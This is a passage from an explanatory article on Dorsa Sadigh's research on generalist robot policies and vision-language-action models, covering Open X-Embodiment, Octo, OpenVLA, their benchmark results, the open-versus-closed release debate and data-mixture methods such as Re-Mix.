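# Dorsa Sadigh's work on open generalist robot policies and vision-language-action models

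## Can one model learn from many robots? The argument and the Open X-Embodiment test

Dorsa Sadigh is a roboticist at Stanford University who studies how robots learn and how they work alongside people. In 2023 and 2024 she co-authored four projects, Open X-Embodiment, RT-H, Octo and OpenVLA, that tried to bring to robotics an approach that had worked in language processing, where researchers train one large model on varied data and people then adapt it to many tasks. Researchers call such a model for robots a generalist robot policy. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement, and a generalist policy can handle many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Laboratories conventionally trained a separate policy for each task and each robot, sometimes for each room.

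Sadigh is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, and is on partial leave until the end of May 2027, according to Stanford's profile page, *Dorsa Sadigh*. Her speaker biography in *Early Career Spotlight*, from a 2025 robotics conference, also lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Much of her earlier work was about predicting how people behave. For a 2016 paper on cars that share the road with human drivers, she and her colleagues had people drive a simulated car among autonomous ones and studied the drivers' behavior, according to Innovators Under 35's profile, *Dorsa Sadigh* (2021).

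### From demonstrations to action tokens

All four projects use imitation learning. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements. Each recording is called an episode (or a trajectory or demonstration). Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs movements close to the recorded ones when given the images and the instruction. The recordings don't explain why a movement worked, so the policy may fail when the table, the lighting or the object changes.

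It may also fail when the robot changes. Roboticists call a particular robot body, including its arm, gripper, cameras and controls, an embodiment. A command that closes one gripper around a cup may leave another beside it. Demonstrations are slow to collect, and a laboratory's old ones can be of little use when it buys a new arm.

Pretrained models can reduce the number needed. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text, mostly from the web, and answers in text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller dataset for a new purpose. Fine-tuning a VLM on robot episodes so that it learns to output movements produces a vision-language-action model (VLA). The term comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Sadigh did not co-author.

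RT-2 represents each movement as a string of eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one that signals the end of the task. The team divided the range of each number except the last into 256 equal bins. A value *a* in a range from *min* to *max* falls into the bin given by the whole-number part of 256 × (*a* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*). If, hypothetically, a hand could move at most ten centimetres either way in one step, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres. An action token is a symbol that stands for one bin. Given a camera image and a question of the form "what action should the robot take to…", the model learns to output the right tokens.

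The model learns to predict movements as language models learn to predict the next word, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web, the RT-2 team mixed web images and text into the robot training, a step they call co-fine-tuning. When the model controls a robot, software restricts its output to action tokens.

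Thirteen robots collected the robot data in an office kitchen over 17 months. In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with several baselines that learned from the same robot data, including RT-1, a much smaller predecessor. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 and RT-1 did about equally well. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. On commands that needed knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person with glasses, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often.

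However, RT-2 did not learn any new motions from the web. It only applied the physical skills in the robot recordings to new things, so it seems that movements have to come from robots, even if web data can supply the meaning of "strawberry". The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and issued only one to three commands a second.

### The sceptical case and Sadigh's reply

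In *Foundation Models for Robotics*, a talk at a control-theory conference in December 2023, Sadigh asked what it would take for robotics to go through the same change as language processing. She defined a foundation model in her slides as one that learns from a large amount of data and then adapts to many tasks. Before arguing for such models, she presented the case against them, under the heading "One Perspective… maybe a compelling one".

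The sceptic in the slides argues that control engineers can ignore foundation models because robotics and control are much harder than predicting the next word. In the sceptic's account, earlier work that gave robots pretrained visual representations reached only 40 to 50% success on simple control tasks, with no real sign of combinatorial generalization, the ability to combine familiar skills and objects in new ways. The sceptic adds that the approach would need infinite data because the world is continuous, that roboticists already knew how to plan tasks without language models, and that planning may not be the bottleneck.

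Sadigh presents this case without adopting it. Her next heading is "Let's Give Foundation Models a Chance". She then discusses how one might build a foundation model for robotics, how to use existing ones, and what to be careful about, rather than answering the objections one by one. She raises open questions under each topic, including whether to curate the data and what the robotic counterpart of bias in language models would be.

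A policy does not need an example of every cup position if nearby positions require similar movements, so the argument from continuity is the sceptic's weakest point as it stands. But a policy does need examples of every kind of movement, as RT-2 showed, and that version of the objection is serious. Brohan and colleagues themselves thought robot data was unlikely to match the billions of tokens and images behind web models in the near future.

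Results from autumn 2026 complicate the claim that control is harder than predicting words. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, direct control of simulated robot arms on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, without fine-tuning it for robots. Astra chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. Its average success rate was 22.48%, ahead of all 40 published robot policies, the best of which reached 19.34%. Unlike the other policies, Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. Its lead came from tasks that depend on understanding. On precision tasks it succeeded 4% of the time, against 16.75% for the top-ranked robot policy. It succeeded 2% of the time at building a tower of blocks, compared with 78.7% for the strongest robot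 policy.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on real hardware, using six tasks with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. The best models scored 45 to 48% on average. These scores are not comparable to the 40 to 50% in Sadigh's slides because they give credit for partial progress, and full completion was relatively rare. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but that is a short period, and a score capped at 100% has room for only one more doubling. Still, advice to ignore foundation models now looks mistaken. The sceptic's case is strongest for tasks that need precision or quick reactions, and policies trained on robot data still lead on precision.

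Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of Robust AI, raised a different doubt in April 2025, at a Stanford conference that Sadigh organised with Karen Liu and Allison Okamura. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025), he warned of repeated cycles of hype, called the present "the age of humanoid theater", and expected at least a decade of steady improvement beyond laboratory demonstrations before robots become reliable and affordable. Sadigh made a more hopeful but modest claim, that "we're finally at a stage" where one can think about how language models and foundation models might influence machines that act physically, and she credited advances in hardware.

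The two positions are compatible. Brooks was talking about how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product, and one can accept that this takes a decade and still think pretraining is the right way to build the demonstration. As an example of pretraining, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told the same audience that the company's robots folded shirts five times faster after pretraining on about 10,000 hours of data and further training on the task itself with roughly 20 hours. Most laboratories have far less than 10,000 hours of their own data, which is the practical argument for pooling it.

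### How Open X-Embodiment pooled the data

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one collection, through a collaboration between 21 institutions. The collection holds more than a million episodes from 22 robot embodiments and covers 527 skills by the team's count. The data are unevenly spread across robots and skills. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets and the largest number of visually distinct scenes, while the xArm and the Google Robot supply the most episodes. Most of the skills are forms of picking things up and putting them down.

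The team converted all the data to RLDS, an existing file format that can hold depth images, different numbers of camera views and different kinds of robot command. A single model, however, needs inputs and outputs of one shape, so the team chose one camera view for each dataset and resized its images to a common resolution. They converted the robot's commands into seven numbers for the hand: position along three axes, rotation about three axes, and the opening of the gripper, or the rates of change of these. They then normalised the numbers within each dataset before sorting them into 256 bins, so that software could convert the model's output back into the units of the robot in use.

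This alignment is coarse, as the team acknowledge. The models lose the extra camera views and depth images that some laboratories had recorded. Seven numbers for one hand also cannot control a second arm or legs, although the collection includes two-armed and four-legged robots. The team also left two large differences between laboratories in place: the coordinate axes do not match, and the numbers can stand for absolute positions, relative positions or velocities, depending on how each robot originally worked. The same output may move one robot's hand a little to the left and send another's to a fixed point in front of its base. The model receives only recent images and an instruction, so it presumably has to infer from the images which robot it is controlling.

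### What RT-1-X and RT-2-X gained

The team trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on pooled data and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters and was trained only on robot data. RT-2-X, whose main version has 55 billion parameters, was trained on robot and web data in about equal parts and later served as the closed baseline for OpenVLA. Both models used 12 datasets from nine kinds of robot arm, which was everything in the collection at the time, so the experiments tested nine embodiments rather than 22. The team ran 3,600 evaluation trials on six robots.

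The team looked for positive transfer, which occurs when training on other robots' data makes a policy better on a given robot than a policy trained only on that robot's own data. They used two baselines. The first, which they call the Original Method, was the model each dataset's creators had built for it. The second was RT-1 trained on that dataset alone. RT-1 has the same architecture as RT-1-X, so any difference between the two should come from the pooled data.

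Laboratories with little data of their own generally did better by adding data from others. Five of the tests used small datasets, on tasks such as routing a cable and opening doors. RT-1-X beat the Original Method on four of the five, and its mean success rate was 50% higher than that of either baseline. This is a relative gain, so a policy that succeeded 40% of the time would rise to 60%.

The large datasets gave a different result. Two laboratories tested policies on tasks from Bridge, a dataset recorded on a small arm called the WidowX, and Google tested six skills on its own robot.

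| Test | Original Method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, WidowX at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, WidowX at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Six skills, Google Robot | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Pooling made the small model worse than RT-1 in all three tests, by 19 percentage points on the Google Robot. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, saying that 35 million parameters were too few to absorb so much varied data, so adding other robots' data hurt performance on a robot that already had plenty of its own. They conclude that the larger RT-2-X outperforms both baselines, and therefore that pooling helps even where data are plentiful if the model is big enough.

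The results support a narrower claim, since RT-2-X clearly beats RT-1 in only one of the three tests, ties in another and trails by a point in the last. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pooling robot data, because RT-2-X is more than a thousand times larger than RT-1 and was also trained on web data. The ten-point lead at Stanford could come from pooling, model size or web training.

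A fairer comparison is between RT-2-X and RT-2, which have the same size and web pretraining and differ mainly in their robot data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%, so pooling data from many robots did not help. The team had partly expected this, because web pretraining already handles that kind of novelty.

The strongest evidence for transfer is a test of what the team call emergent skills. They asked the Google Robot to perform tasks that appeared in the Bridge recordings, which were made on the WidowX, but not in the Google Robot's own data. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When the team retrained RT-2-X without Bridge, the one dataset that contained the skills, its score fell to 42.8%, losing about two thirds of the gain over RT-2. General variety in the data cannot easily explain that drop, though the team say only that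 the WidowX recordings "may indeed be responsible".

RT-2-X still needed web pretraining, even with the pooled robot data. A five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch scored 0% on the emergent skills and 1% on the generalization test. With web pretraining and otherwise identical training, the same model scored 48.7% and 47%. Continuing to mix in web data during robot training had helped the original RT-2 but now made little difference, which the team attribute to the greater diversity of the pooled robot data. The larger model also did better, at least on skills borrowed from another robot. A five-billion-parameter version scored 44.4% on these emergent skills, even with a short history of images that the 55-billion version did not use.

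The experiments show positive transfer when a robot has little data of its own, or when another robot's recordings contain a skill it lacks. For familiar tasks on robots with plenty of data, one of three results was good. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test robots absent from the training data or robots with very different sensors or ways of moving, and that they offer no rule for predicting when transfer will happen.

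### Sadigh's part, and what the pooled data teach

None of this can be read as Sadigh's personal view, because the paper has more than 200 authors, listed alphabetically by first name. She is listed under Google DeepMind, and several of her doctoral students at the time, including Joey Hejna and Suneel Belkhale, are listed under Stanford. She was already interested in the question, and had written *Polybot*, a 2023 paper on training one policy across robots, with Jonathan Yang and Chelsea Finn. But a long author list shows little about what each person did. *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (Yang, Glossop and colleagues, 2024), a smaller project of the same kind, has a contributions statement that credits Sadigh and two other senior researchers with guidance on the project and the technical report, while junior colleagues built the models and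 ran the robots.

*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, a March 2026 paper with Sadigh as the last of three authors, is a better guide to her thinking on pooled data. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) accept that adding other robots' data produces strong and consistent gains, but argue that nobody knows what is being transferred. A policy might pick up movements from the other robots, or a general sense of how a task goes, or the extra images might just make it less sensitive to changes of camera and background.

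To find out, they took π0.5, an existing VLA, and fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations from a target robot, mixed half and half with data from other robots. They kept the architecture and training procedure fixed and varied only the data from the other robots. Some of that data was unpaired, like most of Open X-Embodiment, and some consisted of what they call data analogies, in which two different robots do the same task in the same scene and software aligns the recordings in time. For changes in camera viewpoint, broad variety helped most, but for changes in the shape of the arm and gripper, variety alone helped far less and paired recordings gave the largest gains.

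Overall, their mixture achieved success rates 19% higher in simulation and 22.5% higher on real robots than training on large unpaired datasets such as Open X-Embodiment. The real-robot result covers a few simple tasks, such as putting a pen in a cup, from five random starting positions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The difference between cameras and bodies is more interesting. If it holds up, some of what RT-1-X and RT-2-X gained from other robots was probably visual, and Open X-Embodiment contains few of the matched recordings from which a policy could learn how one gripper's movements correspond to another's.

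## Octo and OpenVLA: can open models match closed ones?

RT-2-X was the strongest model from the Open X-Embodiment project, but laboratories outside Google could not download it, inspect its training or adapt it to a new robot. Sadigh co-authored two attempts at an open alternative, Octo in May 2024 and OpenVLA a month later. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, but its developers may still keep the data and code private. Both teams released weights, code and training data, but OpenVLA is built from parts whose makers published only the weights.

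### The arguments for open and closed development

*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders knew little about the architecture, training or data mixture of earlier vision-language-action models, and that nobody had worked out how to adapt these models to new robots on affordable hardware. RT-2-X's interface did not allow fine-tuning. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier generalist policies also limited users to a fixed set of inputs, often a single camera.

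In the original version of the Bridge data, every demonstration began with a recorded movement of zero, and policies trained on this data often output zeros and froze. The OpenVLA team deleted the first step of each demonstration, which mostly solved the problem. RT-2-X had been trained on the uncorrected data, and outsiders could not retrain it.

Google has cited safety as a reason for caution with its later models. In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics On-Device only to selected "trusted testers" at first, to learn how people used it and how safe it was. After Gemini Robotics 2 launched in July 2026, the company's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, called the safety question "even more pressing" because robots would face many more situations, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Parada was not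 discussing open weights, but her concern supports a gradual release, since a company can correct or withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall downloaded copies. Companies presumably also want a return on robot data they spent years collecting.

The safety argument seems weak for the 2024 models, which often failed at tasks as simple as picking up a vegetable, but stronger for reliable, human-sized robots. The open and closed camps also overlapped. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote both open papers, and the company gave the OpenVLA team access to RT-2-X for testing.

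### Octo: a small policy that accepts new sensors

Octo has 93 million parameters, and its team trained it on 800,000 episodes from 25 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets. Its core is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which processes a sequence of tokens. Each input token is a list of numbers that represents a piece of the input. Task tokens represent the goal, which the user can give as an instruction or a picture of the desired result. A pretrained language model converts an instruction into 16 tokens. Observation tokens represent the camera images. Octo splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 tokens for the main camera and 64 for the wrist camera.

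The team then insert readout tokens, which draw on the task and observation tokens before them. No task or observation token can draw on a readout token, so the readout tokens collect information without changing how the network processes its inputs.

A small network called a diffusion head turns the readout into movements. It starts from random numbers *x* and removes noise in 20 steps, each of the form

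*x*ₖ₋₁ = *α*(*x*ₖ − *γε*(*x*ₖ, *e*, *k*) + fresh noise),

where *e* is the readout, *k* is the step number, *ε* is the network's estimate of the noise, and *α* and *γ* are preset constants. In training, the team add noise to recorded movements and the head learns to predict what they added. The result is a chunk of several consecutive movements.

The diffusion head suits conflicting demonstrations. If half the operators steer left around a cup and half steer right, a policy trained to minimise average squared error may head for the cup. The diffusion head can produce a path to one side, without rounding movements into bins. In a test on the WidowX arm with 40 trials per version, a small Octo succeeded 83% of the time with the diffusion head, 35% with squared error and 18% with RT-2's method of dividing each dimension into 256 bins.

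A laboratory can add a sensor to Octo by attaching a small encoder that produces new observation tokens, or control a different kind of arm by attaching a new output head. In both cases it keeps the pretrained transformer and fine-tunes the whole model on about 100 demonstrations, which takes under five hours on one 24-gigabyte graphics card. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in six settings with 20 trials each. Octo's average success rate was 72%, compared with 20% for a policy trained from scratch and 15% for one built on pretrained visual features. Octo reached 80% with two arms and 70% at inserting a peg using a force sensor that was absent from pretraining, a task on which the policy trained from scratch reached 10%.

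Without fine-tuning, Octo did about as well as RT-2-X on the WidowX and the Google Robot. That comparison used only a few familiar tasks, with ten trials each, and took the WidowX scores for RT-2-X from another paper. In OpenVLA's harder tests, Octo scored 20% on the WidowX and 27% on the Google Robot, far below RT-2-X, the best closed model. Octo was still a good starting point for a laboratory with its own demonstrations.

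Sadigh is the third-to-last of Octo's 19 authors. The contributions statement credits her, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine with guidance throughout the project and feedback on the writing. Her student Joey Hejna ran the evaluations at Stanford.

### OpenVLA: from image to action token

OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and, like RT-2, starts from a vision-language model. Its starting model, Prismatic, is Sadigh's clearest contribution to the project. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of building such models, looking at the training procedure, the handling of images, the choice of language model, and the amount of training and data. Sadigh is the last of the paper's six authors, the position that usually marks the senior researcher. The first author, Siddharth Karamcheti, was her doctoral student, co-advised by Percy Liang, according to *People*, the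 staff page of her laboratory, Stanford ILIAD.

Karamcheti is also one of OpenVLA's three equal lead authors. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* lists Sadigh 15th of 18 authors, among the senior researchers at the end, but her position does not show what she did.

OpenVLA receives one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and an instruction. Two vision encoders process the image in patches. SigLIP supplies features related to meaning, such as what an object is, and DINOv2 supplies finer spatial detail. The model joins the two sets of features for each patch, and a small network called a projector converts them into input for Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. Llama 2 processes the patches and the words together and outputs seven action tokens, one after another. These are the same as RT-2's action tokens, without the one that signals the end of the task.

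Each token stands for one of 256 bins, as in RT-2. Suppose sideways movements range from −5 to +5 centimetres. Each bin then covers 10 ÷ 256 centimetres, or about 0.39 millimetres. A move of +1.2 centimetres lies 6.2 centimetres above the bottom of the range, and 6.2 ÷ 10 × 256 = 158.72, so it falls in bin 158, counting from 0. If the software converts the bin back to its midpoint, the robot moves about 1.19 centimetres.

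The OpenVLA team set the ends of the range at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, rather than RT-2's minimum and maximum, because a few extreme recordings can make the bins too wide. With RT-2's method, one faulty reading of 50 centimetres in each direction would make every bin in the example ten times wider. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 free places for new symbols, so the team overwrote its 256 least used tokens.

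The team trained OpenVLA on 970,000 episodes for 14 days, using 64 A100 processors. They made 27 passes through the data, compared with the usual one or two for language models, because performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted over 95% of the training tokens correctly. They also had to let the vision encoders change during robot training. Earlier work on vision-language models had favoured freezing them, but in a small test with robots, freezing cut the success rate from 80% to 47%.

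### How far OpenVLA beat RT-2-X

OpenVLA beat RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, with about an eighth of the parameters. Each model ran 230 rollouts, 170 on the WidowX and 60 on the Google Robot. Partial success earned half a point on some tasks.

| Test | Rollouts | RT-2-X successes | OpenVLA successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, new appearances and clutter | 50 | 26 | 43.5 |
| WidowX, new positions | 20 | 11 | 12 |
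| WidowX, new sizes and shapes | 30 | 8 | 23 |
| WidowX, new objects, instructions and concepts | 40 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| WidowX, choosing the named object | 30 | 25.5 | 27 |
| Google Robot, familiar tasks | 25 | 18 | 22 |
| Google Robot, unfamiliar tasks | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| All tests | 230 | 133 | 171 |

Of OpenVLA's 38 extra successes, 34 came on the WidowX, nearly all of them in two categories. The team call the models comparable on the Google Robot, where the two tied on unfamiliar tasks. RT-2-X led by one success in 40 rollouts on semantic generalization, the fourth row of the table. The team expected it to do better there because it has more web knowledge and kept web data in its robot training, but a lead that small is no evidence either way.

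The WidowX is also the robot on which the zeros in the Bridge data made RT-2-X freeze. To prevent this, the team always used the model's second most likely action, as RT-2-X's own developers had done. The team reports that this helped a great deal but thinks retraining would have been better. Using the second most likely action could plausibly spoil a careful grasp, and RT-2-X did badly at lifting a small battery (2 of 10, against 7 for OpenVLA) and putting a carrot on a plate (1 against 8).

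OpenVLA also learned from more robot data than RT-2-X, 970,000 episodes compared with 350,000. When the team retrained OpenVLA on Bridge alone, its success rate on eight of the WidowX tasks fell from 76% to 46%. RT-2-X averaged 44% on the same tasks, so OpenVLA's lead there depended on the wider data. Removing DINOv2 as well lowered its success rate by another five points, which is within the margin of error.

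OpenVLA therefore matched the best closed model available for testing, with far fewer parameters. The claim that it was better depends on results from one robot, on which the closed model had a known and correctable disadvantage.

### Fine-tuning on a new robot

Most laboratories want to know how well a model works on their own robot arm after some training. The OpenVLA team fine-tuned its model on seven tasks with Franka arms, using 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, and compared it with Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy learns each task from scratch and, like Octo, generates movements by removing noise.

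Diffusion Policy did better than OpenVLA on two narrow tasks. Under familiar conditions it put a carrot in a bowl 90% of the time, against 70% for OpenVLA, and poured corn into a pot every time, against 50%. OpenVLA did better when the instruction determined which of several objects to handle, scoring 75% at moving the named object onto a plate, against 25%. Its average over the six tabletop tasks was 67%, against 49% for Diffusion Policy and 43% for Octo. Prismatic, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations without earlier robot training, also averaged 43%, so training on pooled robot data first added about 24 points on a new setup. OpenVLA was therefore a good choice for a laboratory that wanted a robot to follow varied instructions, but a laboratory with one repetitive job had little reason to use it.

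Full fine-tuning needed eight A100 processors for 5 to 15 hours per task. The team also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction needs 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers, about 262,000, instead of 16.8 million. LoRA changed 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and scored 68%, against 70%, though with only 33 rollouts each on two tasks. It took 10 to 15 hours on one A100 and used about 60 gigabytes of memory, more than consumer cards had in 2024, although the team describe it as fine-tuning on consumer hardware.

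Once trained, OpenVLA can run in only 7 gigabytes of memory if its weights are stored with 4 bits each, and it performs as well as the original. With 8 bits, its success rate fell from 71% to 58% because the extra arithmetic slowed it to 1.2 commands a second. The 8-bit version matched the original when the robot waited for each command before moving on.

### Speed, cameras and reliability

The team list several limits. OpenVLA accepts one image at a time, with no wrist camera and no memory of earlier images. It issues about six commands a second on a fast consumer graphics card, while some two-armed robots need 50. It typically succeeds less than 90% of the time on the tasks they tested.

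Sadigh worked on the first two herself. In *MiniVLA* (2024), a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Suneel Belkhale and Sadigh replaced Llama 2 with a much smaller language model, which cut the model to one billion parameters and raised its speed from 5 to 12.5 commands a second. On 90 simulated tasks, it matched OpenVLA's success rate of about 62%. Predicting movements in chunks of eight raised this to 77%, and adding either a wrist camera or an earlier image raised it to 82%. But in another simulator, a version with chunks picked up an eggplant 14% of the time, compared with 66% for OpenVLA.

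Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), working without Sadigh, made larger changes to OpenVLA in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, keeps the pretrained model and uses fine-tuning to change how it produces movements. The original generates seven tokens in seven passes through the language model. OFT feeds in empty placeholders for a whole chunk of movements and fills them all in one pass. It also replaces the bins with continuous numbers and can accept images from several cameras and the robot's joint positions.

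On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 76.5% to 90.2% with single-pass chunks, then to 95.3% with continuous numbers instead of bins, and to 97.1% with the extra inputs. Bins had performed much worse in Octo's test, but for this much larger model they lowered the average by only about five points. Simple regression did as well as diffusion.

OFT produces movements 26 times faster than OpenVLA, but it doesn't react to new images 26 times faster. On a two-armed robot running at 25 commands a second, the policy output 25 movements at a time and received no new images until the robot had carried them all out, one second later. It still had the highest average score across four tasks, including folding a shirt, ahead of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Without an added component that adjusts the visual features according to the instruction, the policy approached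 the named object only 33% of the time, no better than chance.

### The open releases in 2026

By 2026 the dispute had partly moved from weights to data. Researchers can fine-tune π0 and its successor π0.5, and Sadigh used π0.5 in her March 2026 study of data analogies. But π0.5's developers keep the pretraining code and much of the data private, as Zhang, Fan and colleagues complain in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026). Zhang and Fan's group pretrained its own model, OpenEAI-VLA, with Open X-Embodiment as the only source of robot data, then fine-tuned it and several rivals on the same demonstrations from a low-cost arm the group had designed.

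| Model | Clear table | Make tea | Fold towel | Fold T-shirt (two arms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 20% | 0% | 0% | not supported |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| OpenEAI-VLA | 94% | 70% | 80% | 83% |

The pooled data have thus stayed useful longer than the policies first trained on them. Judging by the scores, each of the last three tasks probably had only 10 to 15 trials, so OpenEAI-VLA's lead over π0 is about one trial on each. The word "comparable" in the paper's abstract is therefore accurate. The test did not include Google's closed models. The team promise to release their code and models only after a journal or conference accepts the paper.

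OpenVLA-OFT's scores of zero are hard to reconcile with its earlier win over π0 at similar tasks. The robots and demonstrations differed, and in each comparison the team that fine-tuned the competing models was also testing its own. OpenVLA-OFT's 97% on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark, does not settle the matter, because that success did not carry over to making tea. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, a review of conference submissions, warned that simulation leaderboards hide a gap between open research and the frontier.

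Open X-Embodiment did not align the coordinate axes or command conventions of different laboratories, so Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave each dataset its own small adapter to translate its commands into a shared form. When they used a single adapter for all datasets instead, the model could not produce a valid movement on any of the four tasks.

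## More data or better-chosen data? Tests of generalization

In her December 2023 talk, Sadigh listed seven questions about data for a robotics foundation model. One was whether to curate it, and she answered, "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees". Curating means deciding which recordings a model learns from and how often it sees them. Every team that pools datasets does some of this when it sets the data mixture, the share of training that each dataset receives. The RT-1-X, RT-2-X, Octo and OpenVLA teams set theirs largely by judgement.

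The DROID dataset shows why it is hard to tell whether robot policies need more data or better-chosen data. It contains 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions and is among the largest and most varied robot datasets. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OpenVLA team had trouble fitting DROID and sharply reduced its weight in training because it hurt performance. One explanation the paper mentions is that nobody supervised the operators closely enough, so the recordings show too many ways of doing the same thing, which would call for better-chosen data. But the recordings may also have been fine and the model too small, or too rarely trained on them, to absorb the variety. In that case, the remedy would be larger models trained on all of the data.

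### The case for keeping everything

A curator has to guess what later users will need. A filter that removes clumsy episodes may also remove the only example of a robot recovering from a dropped sock.

Ai, Amin and colleagues made the strongest version of this argument in *π0.7* (April 2026), which describes a VLA with about five billion parameters from Physical Intelligence. They object that filtering is laborious, has to be repeated for each task and discards valuable information, and they cite the mutual-information paper, which Sadigh co-wrote, as an example of the practice. They accept that training on everything indiscriminately fails, because the model averages good and bad ways of doing a task, so they keep the bad episodes and label them.

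Each training episode for π0.7 is labeled with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. People also score the episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments where the robot makes a mistake. The model receives these labels in its prompt during training, so it can link them to different ways of moving. When π0.7 controls a robot, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a shorter length than about 85% of the recordings.

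To test the labels, the developers ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained models on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, each with and without labels. Adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse when it was trained without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell.

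The labels are also relevant to another question from Sadigh's slides, whether robots should collect their own data. π0.7 learned partly from episodes recorded while earlier models controlled robots, including failed episodes. When the developers left those episodes out of training, performance fell on all four tasks they checked, including making espresso and building boxes.

This is good evidence that filtering can discard useful data. However, the comparison of dataset sizes covers one task at one company, and the labels require human judgement about quality, which is much of the work of curation. The pooled academic datasets lack such scores. Another of the developers' experiments supports careful selection. They removed either a random 20% of their robot data or the 20% with the most varied tasks, and the second cut hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks far more.

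Some researchers have also worked on both sides. Karl Pertsch co-wrote π0.7 and Sadigh's main paper on data mixtures, and Ashwin Balakrishna co-wrote the mutual-information paper.

### How Re-Mix sets a mixture

*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024), on which Sadigh is the last of five authors, replaced expert judgement with a calculation. The method has four stages and assigns a weight to each dataset, or to each scene within a dataset, rather than scoring individual episodes.

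First, the team rescale the movements in each dataset to the same average and spread, then sort them into bins. Without this step, a dataset with large movements would produce large errors and get more weight for that reason alone. The team showed this by mixing real Bridge recordings with others whose movements they had replaced with random noise, which no policy can learn to predict. When they only scaled the real movements to a fixed range, the calculation gave 94% of the weight to the noise, compared with 16% when the averages and spreads matched.

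Second, they train a reference model on all the data, sampling each dataset in proportion to its size. They stop training before the model starts to memorise any dataset.

Third, they train a new policy and adjust the weights as it learns. The policy tries to minimise, and the weights try to maximise, the sum

Σ *w*ᵢ × (*L*ᵢ(policy) − *L*ᵢ(reference)),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of dataset *i* and *L*ᵢ is the average prediction error, or loss, on it. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. At each step the calculation multiplies every weight by exp(*η* × excess loss), where *η* is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

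Suppose dataset A is so noisy that no model can get its loss below 0.90, and the policy and the reference both have a loss of 0.90 on it. On dataset B, the policy's loss is 0.60 and the reference's is 0.50. The excess loss is 0 on A and 0.10 on B, so Re-Mix moves weight to B. With *η* at 0.01, a thousand steps at that gap would make B's weight about 2.7 times A's, if they started equal. A method that favoured the highest loss would instead put its weight on A, where the policy can't improve. Re-Mix also moves weight away from a dataset on which both models have low loss.

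Finally, the team average the weights over the whole run and use them to train the policy they want, which can be of a different type. They used a diffusion policy.

The table gives the results for 11 of the datasets behind RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

| Dataset | Share by size | Expert weights | Re-Mix weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Google Robot) | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
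| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Seven smaller datasets | 8.1% | 16.4% | 9.3% |

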